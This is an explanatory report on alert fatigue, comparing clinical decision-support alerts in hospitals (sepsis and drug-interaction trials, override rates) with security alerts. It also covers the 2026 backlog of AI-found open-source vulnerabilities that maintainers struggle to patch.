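An alert for sepsis has a clearer next step than one for kidney injury, because patients with sepsis need antibiotics quickly. A large trial in Saudi Arabia tested a very simple sepsis alert. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 45 wards with about 60,000 patients switched it on at different times between 2019 and 2021, in random order. If a patient met two of three warning criteria, the nurse and the physician both got an alert. They were expected to acknowledge it, document it and act if necessary, and ward staff were trained beforehand.

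*Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (Patient Safety Learning, 2024) reports that deaths in hospital within 90 days were significantly lower with the alert. A weakness of the design is that more wards had the alert later in the trial, so researchers have to separate its effect from everything else that changed in those years, including the pandemic.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes two smaller randomized trials in emergency departments. In one, with 598 sepsis patients, the system flagged possible sepsis in the record and notified a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, up from 22.5. In the other, at a Thai hospital, an AI alert raised the share of patients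 who got antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%. The median time fell only from 50 minutes to 46, perhaps because the department was already fast.

Evidence from places with fewer resources is less encouraging. *Vital sign-based Early Warning Scores in low- and middle-income countries*, another 2026 review, found five studies that measured deaths, and none found a significant difference. But in *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a non-randomized study of smaller, secondary hospitals in Korea, fewer sepsis patients died after the hospitals introduced the system, although staff didn't respond significantly faster to its alerts.

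Meta-analyses disagree about how alerts affect mortality. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which emergency departments with sepsis alerts had 19% lower mortality. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) included only randomized trials of systems that monitor patients for deterioration outside intensive care. The odds ratio for death was 1.22 (95% credible interval 0.61 to 2.31) for systems based on predictive models and 0.91 (0.35 to 2.30) for systems based on fixed rules. Both intervals allow for anything from a large benefit to serious harm, and Yin and colleagues have very low confidence in the estimates.

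Yin and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the large positive trials, because it can't have included them. Their analysis of deaths covered only 13,716 observations, fewer than any one of the CONCERN, electrocardiogram and Saudi trials. They excluded hazard ratios, which CONCERN reported, from the main calculation. They also handled trials separately if the alert came with a broader program of response. This makes the comparison cleaner but may leave out the arrangements most likely to work.

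### What trials leave out about the hospital

Even a convincing trial is hard to apply elsewhere without a description of the hospital where it took place. *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System (CDSS)* (Chen, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 106 randomized trials of software that helps clinicians make decisions, 96 of which included alerts. Only six of the 106 mentioned whether the site already had other decision support, and only 14 measured alert fatigue or asked users about it. The kidney trial was unusual in checking whether other alerts affected its results.

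Suppose a nurse can investigate 40 alerts a day, and a trial adds 10 a day. On a ward that already has 20 alerts a day, she can investigate all 30. On a ward that already has 60, she can investigate only 40 of the 70. If she picks them at random, she misses about four of the new alerts a day on average and investigates about six fewer of the old ones than before. The same alert could therefore reduce deaths on the quieter ward but increase them on the busier one. If a paper doesn't report how many alerts each ward had, other hospitals can't tell which result to expect.

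Training and feedback also make results hard to apply elsewhere. In 47 of the trials, researchers added at least one such measure, so the alert may not account for the whole effect. Chen and colleagues cite a diabetes tool that doctors largely stopped using within a year after the accompanying incentives ended. They warn against treating decision support like a drug, which has much the same biological effect in similar patients everywhere.

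The number of successful trials can also be misleading. The main result was positive in 65 of the 106 trials, but in 60 the main result measured only what clinicians did, such as which tests they ordered. The kidney alert could have counted as a success by that standard.

### Separating the alert from the hospital

The table compares who received the alerts and what they could do immediately.

| Alert | Who received it | What they could do at once | Main result |
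|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury, six US hospitals | Anyone who could order treatment | Order tests from a linked list | No overall benefit; more deaths at two hospitals |
| CONCERN | The whole care team | Call for help under existing rules | Fewer deaths |
| Electrocardiogram | The patient's doctor | Order tests, monitoring or intensive care | Fewer deaths |
| Sepsis, Saudi Arabia | Nurse and physician | Acknowledge, document and treat | Fewer deaths |
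| Sepsis flag with pharmacist | Emergency staff and a pharmacist | Speed up antibiotics | Earlier antibiotics |

In the successful trials, recipients could quickly start something that was likely to help. They also learned something new from some of the alerts. Chin Lin told Merschel that patients with less obvious signs of illness benefited most, since doctors would have treated the others intensively anyway. In the kidney trial, by contrast, 63% of patients without visible alerts had the diagnosis in their records by the end of their stay, so many alerts probably repeated what the doctor already knew.

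More advanced technology doesn't explain the pattern, because the Saudi alert used a basic rule. The way alerts appear doesn't explain it either, because two trials found fewer deaths with different kinds of alert: the CONCERN icon, which interrupted nobody, and the text messages in Taiwan, which presumably did interrupt people. Any single explanation is tentative, because there are so few trials and they differ in so many ways.

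The effect of a hospital's capacity is even harder to determine. The kidney trial comes closest to showing it, because it used the same alert at very different hospitals. But the trial randomized only which patients had alerts, so differences between the hospitals other than staffing could explain any difference in their results. CONCERN's main results combine academic and community hospitals, so they don't show whether the smaller hospitals benefited as much.

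A trial could test whether the main obstacle is the alert or staffing by varying both. Some wards would get the alert, some an extra nurse, some both and some neither. If the alert reduced deaths only on wards with the extra nurse, the main obstacle would be staffing. If it made no difference even there, the problem would more likely be the alert or the treatment. Such a trial would have to be large. If the extra nurse changed the alert's effect by as much as the alert's average effect, researchers would need about four times as many patients to detect that change as to detect the average effect, and CONCERN already used 74 units.

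A cheaper option is for an ordinary trial to record how long each alert waits for a response and how many staff are on duty. Busy shifts differ from quiet ones in other ways, so these records couldn't prove that understaffing made an alert fail. They could still show whether the alert's benefit disappeared when the ward was full.

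## How clinicians respond to alerts in everyday use

Hospital software usually logs each alert it displays and what the clinician clicked in response. In these logs, which cover millions of alerts on ordinary shifts, clinicians dismiss most alerts.

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of alerts about drugs that may be dangerous together. It estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%), with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that clinicians at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts of various types. The hospitals' software produced more than three alerts for every drug ordered for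 an inpatient.

HarmoniMD, a company that sells hospital software, cites a 2025 analysis of an academic medical center where clinicians overrode 93.5% of 196,225 alerts in 2023. It gives an override rate of 98.9% for drug allergy alerts. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, found the same rate for 2023 at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital, so both of HarmoniMD's figures probably come from that hospital.

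Masud and colleagues examined 101,492 allergy alerts to find out why prescribers dismissed nearly all of them. Only 9.7% concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest were for related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded. A doctor who knows a patient has taken codeine safely has good reason to dismiss a warning about it.

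But Masud and colleagues didn't confirm that the earlier doses had caused no reaction. Prescribers also overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of alerts about milder ones. By Ray and colleagues' reasoning, such similar rates suggest alert fatigue, although they could also arise if nearly all the alerts were false.

A few types of alert can account for much of a hospital's overrides. At the institution studied in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, 11 of about 1,500 types of interruptive alert made up nearly half of all overrides. Clinicians overrode about 95% of the alerts of those 11 types and 75% of the others.

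Clinicians respond to some alerts much more often than to others. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers an alert for patients whose genes make them break down certain painkillers slowly. Clinicians accepted 63% of 2,361 alerts. They accepted only 40% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, which means they accepted about 96% of the rest, where the warning was likely to be new to them.

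### Which overrides were mistakes

To find out whether an override was a mistake, researchers have to look at the patient's record. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overrides, and in many of them pharmacists or doctors checked the records. The table gives the range of results for four types of alert.

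| Type of alert | Alerts that clinicians overrode | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drugs risky for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Overrides of allergy alerts were usually right, which fits what Masud and colleagues found in Alabama. For drug interaction alerts, the range is too wide to give a useful estimate for a typical hospital. O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similar spread, with 3.2% to over 90% of overrides being inappropriate. If clinicians override 80 of 100 alerts, that would mean anywhere from about 3 mistakes to more than 70.

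Two hospitals can have high override rates for different reasons, as alerts about patients with poor kidney function show. Becker's Hospital Review, in *73% of medication-related EHR alerts are overridden*, describes a study led by Karen Nanji of a 793-bed teaching hospital. Reviewers judged about 60% of all overrides appropriate, but only 2.2% of those involving kidney alerts. EHRIntelligence, another trade publication, describes a study in which clinicians overrode all 42,195 kidney alerts. Its reviewers judged 90.5% of overrides appropriate when the alert recommended a different dose, and 76.5% when it recommended avoiding the drug. Only 12.5% of the dose alerts were themselves appropriate, so clinicians were mostly right to override them.

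Some of the variation in how many overrides are judged appropriate comes from the reviewers' criteria. Poly and colleagues report that reviewers within a study agreed closely, but each research team wrote its own criteria. In intensive care, one team judged none of the overrides of drug interaction alerts appropriate, while another judged 82% appropriate.

The reasons clinicians give for overriding alerts are also weak evidence. "Will monitor" is among the most common, but it is a good reason only if someone then orders the blood test. Doctors in Alabama told Masud and colleagues that they often anticipated false alerts and picked a meaningless reason, such as the default option.

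### What happened to the patients

Few researchers have followed patients after an override. Only five of O'Sullivan and colleagues' 44 studies assessed clinical outcomes. Five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review looked at adverse drug events (harm from a medicine), and all five found more after inappropriate overrides. Masud and colleagues cite an intensive care study in which the risk was six times as high. In the study of 42,195 kidney alerts, the researchers identified five adverse drug events, four of which resulted from inappropriate overrides.

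These comparisons probably exaggerate how much harm the overrides caused. Reviewers tend to call an override inappropriate when the alert was correct, and patients with a real drug interaction are in more danger than patients with a false alert, whatever the doctor does. A reviewer who knows that a patient was harmed may also judge the decision more harshly. Still, a sixfold difference is large, and at least some of it probably came from the decisions themselves.

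Making an alert very hard to override can also cause harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, describes an alert meant to stop doctors from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. The alert delayed the antibiotic for some patients who needed it, and some doctors stopped warfarin by mistake. The researchers testing the alert ended their trial early.

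The same review found that alerts improved prescribing in 58 of the 69 studies. Most had weak designs, often comparing prescriptions before and after a hospital introduced an alert, so the true benefit may be smaller. Alerts can improve prescribing even when doctors override most of them. If doctors accept 5% of 1,000 alerts a month, they change 50 prescriptions, and some of those changes may prevent serious harm.

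### Measuring fatigue over time

Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a lasting fall in the share of appropriate responses, which avoids counting every override as a mistake. Requiring the fall to last helps exclude temporary causes, such as a busy flu season. Researchers could test the measure by checking whether such falls tend to follow an increase in the number of alerts, or occur among staff who feel overloaded or distrust the system.

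False alerts can hide a serious decline in how staff respond to true ones. Suppose a ward gets 100 alerts a month, of which 20 are true. At first, staff act on 18 of the true alerts and 4 of the false ones, so 94% of their responses are appropriate. A year later they dismiss every alert, including those for patients who need help. The share of appropriate responses falls only to 80%, because 80 of the alerts are false. Hospitals could avoid this by tracking responses to true alerts separately.

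That would require someone to decide which alerts were true, and reviewing every chart is expensive. A hospital could instead review a random sample each month, using the same criteria each time. It should also follow the same clinicians where possible, because a ward's average can fall when experienced nurses leave, even if nobody is more fatigued.

### Workload, repetition and habit

At least two theories describe how alerts wear people down. One is overload, in which a clinician gets too much information to pick out what matters. Another is desensitization, in which people stop noticing an alert because they have seen it so often. The remedies differ, since changing an alert's appearance might help with desensitization but would do little for a doctor who gets six alerts at once.

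Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both theories with records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centers in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received about 326,000 drug alerts and about 1.3 million reminders, for example about vaccines and cancer screening. The typical clinician accepted almost none of the drug alerts and about 19% of the reminders.

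Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, with acceptance 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no clear difference.

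If the extra reminders cause the fall in acceptance rates, adding one can reduce the total number that clinicians act on. Suppose a doctor gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With a fourth, her acceptance rate would fall to 14%, and she would accept 0.56 per visit. With a fifth, she would accept 0.49. Under these assumptions, a clinic that adds a useful reminder when doctors already get several could end up with fewer vaccinations and screening tests.

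But the data can't establish that the reminders caused the lower acceptance. Clinicians with more reminders per visit may have had patients with more complicated problems, which Ancker and colleagues could only partly adjust for. Repeats may also result from low acceptance. A reminder about an overdue test may keep returning until someone orders the test, so a doctor who dismisses more reminders will see more repeats. When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode 87.9% of its repeats, compared with 51.9% when they had first accepted it.

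Annual visits are also a crude measure of workload. A part-time doctor with 600 visits a year may be just as rushed on her working days as a full-time doctor with 2,000. Ancker and colleagues had no data on time pressure or interruptions, so their result doesn't show that busy clinicians respond as well as others.

To test for desensitization, the researchers followed six new reminders for at least six months each. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder for older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Over a longer period, the painkiller alert also showed little sign of desensitization, with acceptance staying between 60% and 66% every year from 2020 to 2024.

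This is some evidence against simple desensitization, but six reminders are very few. Clinicians who already received more than 4,000 reminders a year may also have stopped paying close attention before the new ones arrived. Ancker and colleagues cite another study, however, in which doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Doctors may lose interest faster in alerts that help a researcher than in alerts that help the patient they are seeing, but nobody has tested that explanation here.

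### Two systems for predicting sepsis

Sepsis alerts take more work to check than most drug alerts, because a clinician has to examine the patient to tell whether the alert is right. Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In a 2021 study, Wong, Otles and colleagues found that the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%, so it missed two thirds of patients with sepsis, and about seven in eight of its alerts were false.

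*Transforming sepsis management* reports about 109 alerts per true case for the same model, far more than the roughly eight implied by a positive predictive value of 12%. This is probably because each patient is counted once per hospital stay in the lower figure, while in the higher one repeated alerts are counted and sepsis must follow soon afterward. The higher figure is closer to the experience of a nurse who has to respond to every alert.

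Results for the first version also varied greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. One weakness was that the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so she may learn nothing new from an alert that depends on her order.

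Epic released a second version in 2022 that each hospital can train on its own patients, instead of relying on the same fixed weights everywhere. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, using 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems. To make the comparison fair, they set each version's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

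The table also includes the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis model that researchers tested at five hospitals with about 590,000 patients.

| System and test | AUROC | Alerts that were true |
|---|---|---|
| Epic version 1, 2021 test | 0.63 | 12% |
| Epic version 1, four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
| Epic version 2, four health systems | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| TREWS, five hospitals | 0.88 | about 27% |

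The second version of Epic's model did better than the first at all four health systems, and at some of them the share of its alerts that were true was about the same as in the TREWS test. Base rates and sensitivity may have differed between the tests, so this doesn't show that the two systems are equally good. *Transforming sepsis management* reports that TREWS is in clinical use in the US but produces many false alarms and needs calibration at each site.

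Even with the new version, staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. If they evaluated each patient only once per stay, they would need to see four to eight patients to find one case. The share of true alerts was higher over a whole stay because sepsis had much longer to appear. These results suit a watch list better than an alarm that calls staff to the bedside.

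The 60% sensitivity is also somewhat overstated. The second version isn't reliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients accounted for 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. Counting them as missed would reduce the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. A hospital could catch some of these cases by running blood counts faster, without changing the model.

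Thresholds don't transfer well between health systems. A threshold of 14 out of 100 caught 60% of cases at Michigan, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could use a threshold of 37. Michigan would miss many more patients if it used Emory's threshold. As of August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the second version, but more than 100 organizations still used the first.

Wong and colleagues measured accuracy and did not study whether patients lived longer. Their definition of sepsis also required a doctor to have ordered antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for infection, so patients whose sepsis nobody recognized aren't counted as missed cases. An alert could also prompt a doctor to order both, making the alert more likely to be counted as correct, although the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change noticeably after the new version arrived.

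### Why quick responses can be misleading

Hospitals with a system such as TREWS can compare the death rate of patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with that of patients whose alert went unconfirmed for longer. A lower rate in the first group may mean that quick responses saved lives, but the rates could have differed even if speed made no difference.

Suppose 100 patients have obvious sepsis and a 10% risk of death, and another 100 have confusing symptoms and a 20% risk. Clinicians confirm 80 of the obvious cases within three hours but only 40 of the confusing ones. If responding quickly had no effect on the risk of death, 16 of the 120 patients with quick responses would die (13.3%), compared with 14 of the 80 with slow responses (17.5%). There would be about four fewer deaths per 100 patients after quick responses, only because more of those patients had obvious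 sepsis and therefore a lower risk to begin with.

Staffing can create the same impression. Nurses on a well-staffed ward confirm alerts sooner, but they also give drugs on time and notice when a patient gets worse. Their patients might do better even if the hospital turned the alert off. Researchers can adjust for age, test results and other recorded differences, but hospital records rarely show how confusing a case seemed or how stretched the ward was at the time.

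The bias can also run in the opposite direction, because clinicians may respond faster to sicker patients. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* reports that doctors in a Korean emergency department overrode 57% of medication alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill. If sepsis alerts follow the same pattern, the quick-response group would include more patients at high risk of dying, and the comparison could fail to show a real benefit.

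The same problem affects evidence about treatment delays. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research in which each hour of delay was associated with a 4% increase in mortality. There are good medical reasons to treat sepsis quickly, but patients who wait longer may also be harder to diagnose or have arrived when the hospital was busier.

Randomizing the alert, as the Saudi sepsis trial did, removes much of this bias but doesn't isolate the effect of a faster response. To measure that, a hospital could send every alert to the usual staff and also send a randomly chosen half to an extra nurse, who would see the patient within an hour. If fewer of the patients assigned to the extra nurse died, that would be good evidence that the additional, faster response helped, because chance decided who got it.

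## Security alerts and the 2026 surge of AI-found software flaws

Hospital alerts are often wrong, so it can be hard to tell whether a slow response comes from bad alerts or busy staff. Computer security offers a clearer test. In 2026 AI systems found thousands of flaws in widely used software, and outside experts confirmed more than nine in ten of those they checked. The people who had to repair the flaws still fell further behind. Security also has an older problem that is more like the hospitals', because analysts spend much of the day on alerts that turn out not to be threats.

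### How an alert moves through a security operations center

A security operations center is the team that watches an organization's computers for attacks. Its software collects records of logins, file changes and network traffic, and raises an alert when something matches a rule or looks unusual. A junior analyst usually reviews the alert first and either closes it or escalates it to a more experienced colleague, who works out what happened and how far it has spread. Then somebody has to act, perhaps by locking an account or disconnecting a laptop. This often requires another department's agreement and may interrupt an employee's work.

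Attacks are rare compared with ordinary activity, so even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alerts. Suppose a company records a million logins a day and an intruder makes 10 of them. A detector that catches all 10 and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest raises about 1,010 alerts, of which 1% are true. Checking them at ten minutes each would keep 21 analysts busy for an eight-hour shift.

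Many of the alerts that analysts call false are correct detections of suspicious activity that has a legitimate reason. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centers and interviewed 21, and concluded that most of the supposedly false alerts were these "benign triggers". For example, an administrator who copies thousands of files at two in the morning looks like a thief to an analyst who doesn't know that the company is moving offices that weekend.

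A better detector might still raise such alerts, because they would be accurate about what happened. The analyst needs to know the company, and Cohen and Levinthal doubted that an organization could buy such knowledge quickly. The study is small, relies on analysts' own impressions and predates many of the AI tools that companies now sell for sorting alerts. Vendors publish larger surveys, but those that sell software to reduce alerts benefit from the finding that analysts are overwhelmed.

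In late 2013 thieves stole about 40 million payment card numbers from Target, a US retailer. *Missed Alarms and 40 Million Stolen Credit Card Numbers* (Riley et al., 2014), a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation, reports that Target's security software flagged the thieves' program on November 30, before the stolen numbers had left the company. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alert to Target's security operations center in Minneapolis, which took no action, and more alerts followed on December 2. The software could have deleted the program automatically, but Target's staff had turned that function off. Target removed the program only in mid-December, after federal investigators contacted the company.

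Target later said that its team had looked at the activity and decided it didn't need immediate follow-up. The alert therefore reached the right people, and they misjudged it. It is harder to tell whether they were careless without knowing how many similar alerts they handled that week and how many were false.

### From a flaw to an installed repair

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could exploit, for example to read private messages or take over a computer. In April 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, launched Project Glasswing, which gave partner organizations a model called Claude Mythos Preview to search their software for vulnerabilities. The project had about 50 partners by May. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which let anyone read and use their code and often depend on volunteers.

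Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, describes a flaw the model found in wolfSSL, encryption software used by billions of devices. The flaw could have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors.

A finding like this has to pass through several organizations before anyone is safer. The model produces a candidate, which may be only a crash or a hypothesis. One of six outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic itself, reproduces the problem and judges how serious it is. If the problem is real and has no fix yet, the project's maintainers get a private report and, by convention, about 90 days before the details become public. They write, test and release a patch, which everyone who uses the software then has to install.

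No single organization controls the whole process from finding a software flaw to installing the patch, whereas a hospital employs both the nurse who sees an alert and the doctor who has to respond. Anthropic can't order a volunteer to write a patch, and the volunteer can't make a bank install it. Anthropic (2026) warns on its public dashboard that a released patch may not be widely installed, so its figures don't measure how many systems are protected.

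### More reports than repairs

The table compares the open-source figures for two dates. The May 22 counts of reports, projects and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list that includes a copy of the dashboard's text.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates the AI had found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
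| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports with a known patch | 6% | 12% |
| Reports without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of reports without a patch tripled, even though the share with one doubled. Between the two dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three. At that rate of patching, they would need almost four years to patch the rest, even if no more reports arrived.

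False alarms don't explain much of this. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94% as real, whereas only about one in eight alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model was true. But the firms' sample may not have been typical, because Anthropic gives priority to flaws that look serious. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. The share of reports to maintainers that described real flaws could therefore be lower than 94%.

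In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most maintainers were still within the 90-day period, some had probably released patches without announcing them, and many were overloaded. Several told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly so they had time to design patches.

The first of these reasons was a good one in May, when the program was only weeks old, but it explains less now. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports by May 22, and the 90-day period for all of them ended in August. Even if all 629 patches counted by November 2 were for flaws in those reports, they would cover only 39% of them. If several hundred of the reports were duplicates, the figure would still be only about half. Unannounced patches could raise it further, but nobody outside Anthropic can easily tell by how much.

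Anthropic also said in May that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably includes only patched flaws. Of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic estimated it had reported by then, 455 were still unpatched, so the typical wait was probably much longer.

The finder's side has a second backlog. At least 28,000 of November's candidates had neither been reviewed by outside firms nor sent straight to maintainers. Anthropic says many confirmed flaws also remain unreported because of limited capacity. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by that route. Some of the other 4,147 were duplicates or already known, so fewer than that were still waiting. In May, 827 confirmed serious flaws were waiting to be reported.

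Sending all of these reports at once would do little to help maintainers who already can't keep up. But holding them back is also risky, because an attacker with a similar model could find the same flaws before the maintainers know about them.

### Doubts about the figures

Almost all of these numbers come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in showing that its model finds serious flaws. The security writer Bruce Schneier was suspicious of them early on. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he found it odd that almost none of the flaws had been patched and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. He also rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

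Anthropic keeps the details private because attackers could use them before people install the patches. In the meantime, it publishes a kind of digital fingerprint of each finding. When the details come out, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint, so Anthropic can't quietly rewrite a finding. But the fingerprint doesn't show whether the flaw is real or dangerous, so it only partly answers Schneier.

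The most detailed criticism comes from Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information that helps companies decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares Anthropic's dashboard with its ledger, which lists individual findings. The dashboard counted 421 patches, but the ledger showed only 202 fixed findings. Part of the gap could be because the two are updated at different times, but Garrity suspected that Anthropic had compiled the ledger with AI and not reviewed it enough.

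Garrity also noticed that Anthropic had withdrawn 245 entries, more than it had marked as fixed, and questioned whether over 90% of the findings could be valid. The withdrawals don't directly show that the findings were invalid, because an entry also counts as withdrawn if someone edits its details and it gets a new fingerprint, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains. The same page says, however, that the "true positive" rate includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. A finding can therefore be correct and still give a maintainer nothing useful to do, like the benign triggers that security analysts complain about.

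Severity ratings are a bigger problem for anyone trying to set priorities. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. A maintainer may give a lower rating because they know, for instance, that an attacker can't reach the faulty code in normal use. Ranking was one of the best ways to use limited staff in the earlier hospital example, but a label that applies to nine in ten findings does little to rank them.

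Delay also makes reports less useful. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck's earlier analysis of the ledger described a similar case in OpenSSL, software that encrypts internet traffic. The security firm AISLE had found the flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. This will probably happen more often as more people search the same code with similar models.

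Many of the flaws still appear to be real. Garrity himself calls AI tools incredibly valuable for finding vulnerabilities, and the 629 patches are better evidence than any confirmation rate, because someone who knew the software thought each problem was worth fixing. The doubts are mainly about how many of the remaining thousands are also worth fixing.

### Volunteers, companies and banks

OpenSSL's security inbox used to get about nine reports and enquiries a month. By August 2026 it was getting roughly 70, its team told Infosecurity Magazine. Assuming, as a guess, that each one takes two hours to read and answer, the workload rose from 18 hours a month to 140. That is most of a full-time job, not counting the time needed to fix any flaws.

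Developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, received many duplicate reports of flaws. In May, Linux's founder, Linus Torvalds, called the confidential list for such reports "almost entirely unmanageable" because people using the same AI tools kept sending in the same findings, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Secrecy adds to the duplication because researchers outside a private list can't see which flaws have already been reported.

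Until recently, the main complaint was about the quality of reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool cURL, stopped paying rewards for bug reports in January 2026 because so many were poor reports written with AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he has since come to value AI for finding vulnerabilities. Garrity cites Stenberg's account of five findings that Mythos made in cURL, of which three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. Five findings are too few to contradict the 94% figure, but whoever reads them still has to spend time on all five.

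Some open-source projects have nobody to read a report. Christopher Robinson, technology chief at the Open Source Security Foundation, estimates that between 16% and 40% of open-source projects are abandoned or retired but still in use. An accurate warning about one of these projects fails at the second step of the chain because there is no right person to receive it.

Companies that repair their own code have done much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. Anthropic also reported that customers of Claude Security, a tool for scanning and repairing a company's own code, had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using a model less capable than Mythos. Open-source maintainers had patched 97 by about the same date.

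Anthropic attributes most of the difference to these companies fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a private disclosure process. That is plausible, but the comparison isn't controlled. A company can choose when to scan and assign staff beforehand, and many of the 2,100 flaws may have been easy to fix. Anthropic also sells the tool. Even so, a better detector can't explain the difference, because the weaker model led to far more repairs.

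A large bank can hire extra people to fix its software, an option that a volunteer project doesn't have. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. But contractors need time to learn which of a bank's old systems depend on one another, so they may fix fewer flaws in the first months than their number suggests.

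Money helps less when the faulty code belongs to someone else. Two other big banks, BNY and JPMorgan Chase, approached the software security company Chainguard because they could use AI to find flaws in open-source software but weren't equipped to fix them at that scale. Chainguard and its partners then set up Athena, which shares findings among members and fixes the flaws privately before disclosure. IBM and Red Hat have committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to a similar service called Lightwell.

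The Linux Foundation's Akrites program tries to help the maintainers themselves. Robinson, who is also its technology chief, told Infosecurity Magazine that anyone who reports a flaw through Akrites must also supply a patch. Akrites engineers then remove duplicates, test the patch and submit it to the maintainers for review. About 30% of the thousands of reports it received in its first two months were duplicates, so removing them alone would save maintainers a lot of reading.

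Robinson hopes Akrites will produce dozens to hundreds of patches a day, compared with about three a day for Glasswing's open-source findings. That goal was set before the platform opened, and Garrity told the magazine that promoting such a project is much easier than coordinating disclosures at scale. Athena's count of more than 40,000 vulnerabilities "processed" by early July is also hard to interpret, because processing a flaw may not mean repairing it.

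Requiring a patch also moves some of the work to a later step, because a maintainer still has to check that the patch fixes the flaw and doesn't break something else. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* describes a reviewer who gave up part of the job because poor AI-written patches wasted time. A bad patch may take longer to reject than a bad report, because the reviewer has to understand the proposed code as well as the problem.

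### Whether the flood has peaked

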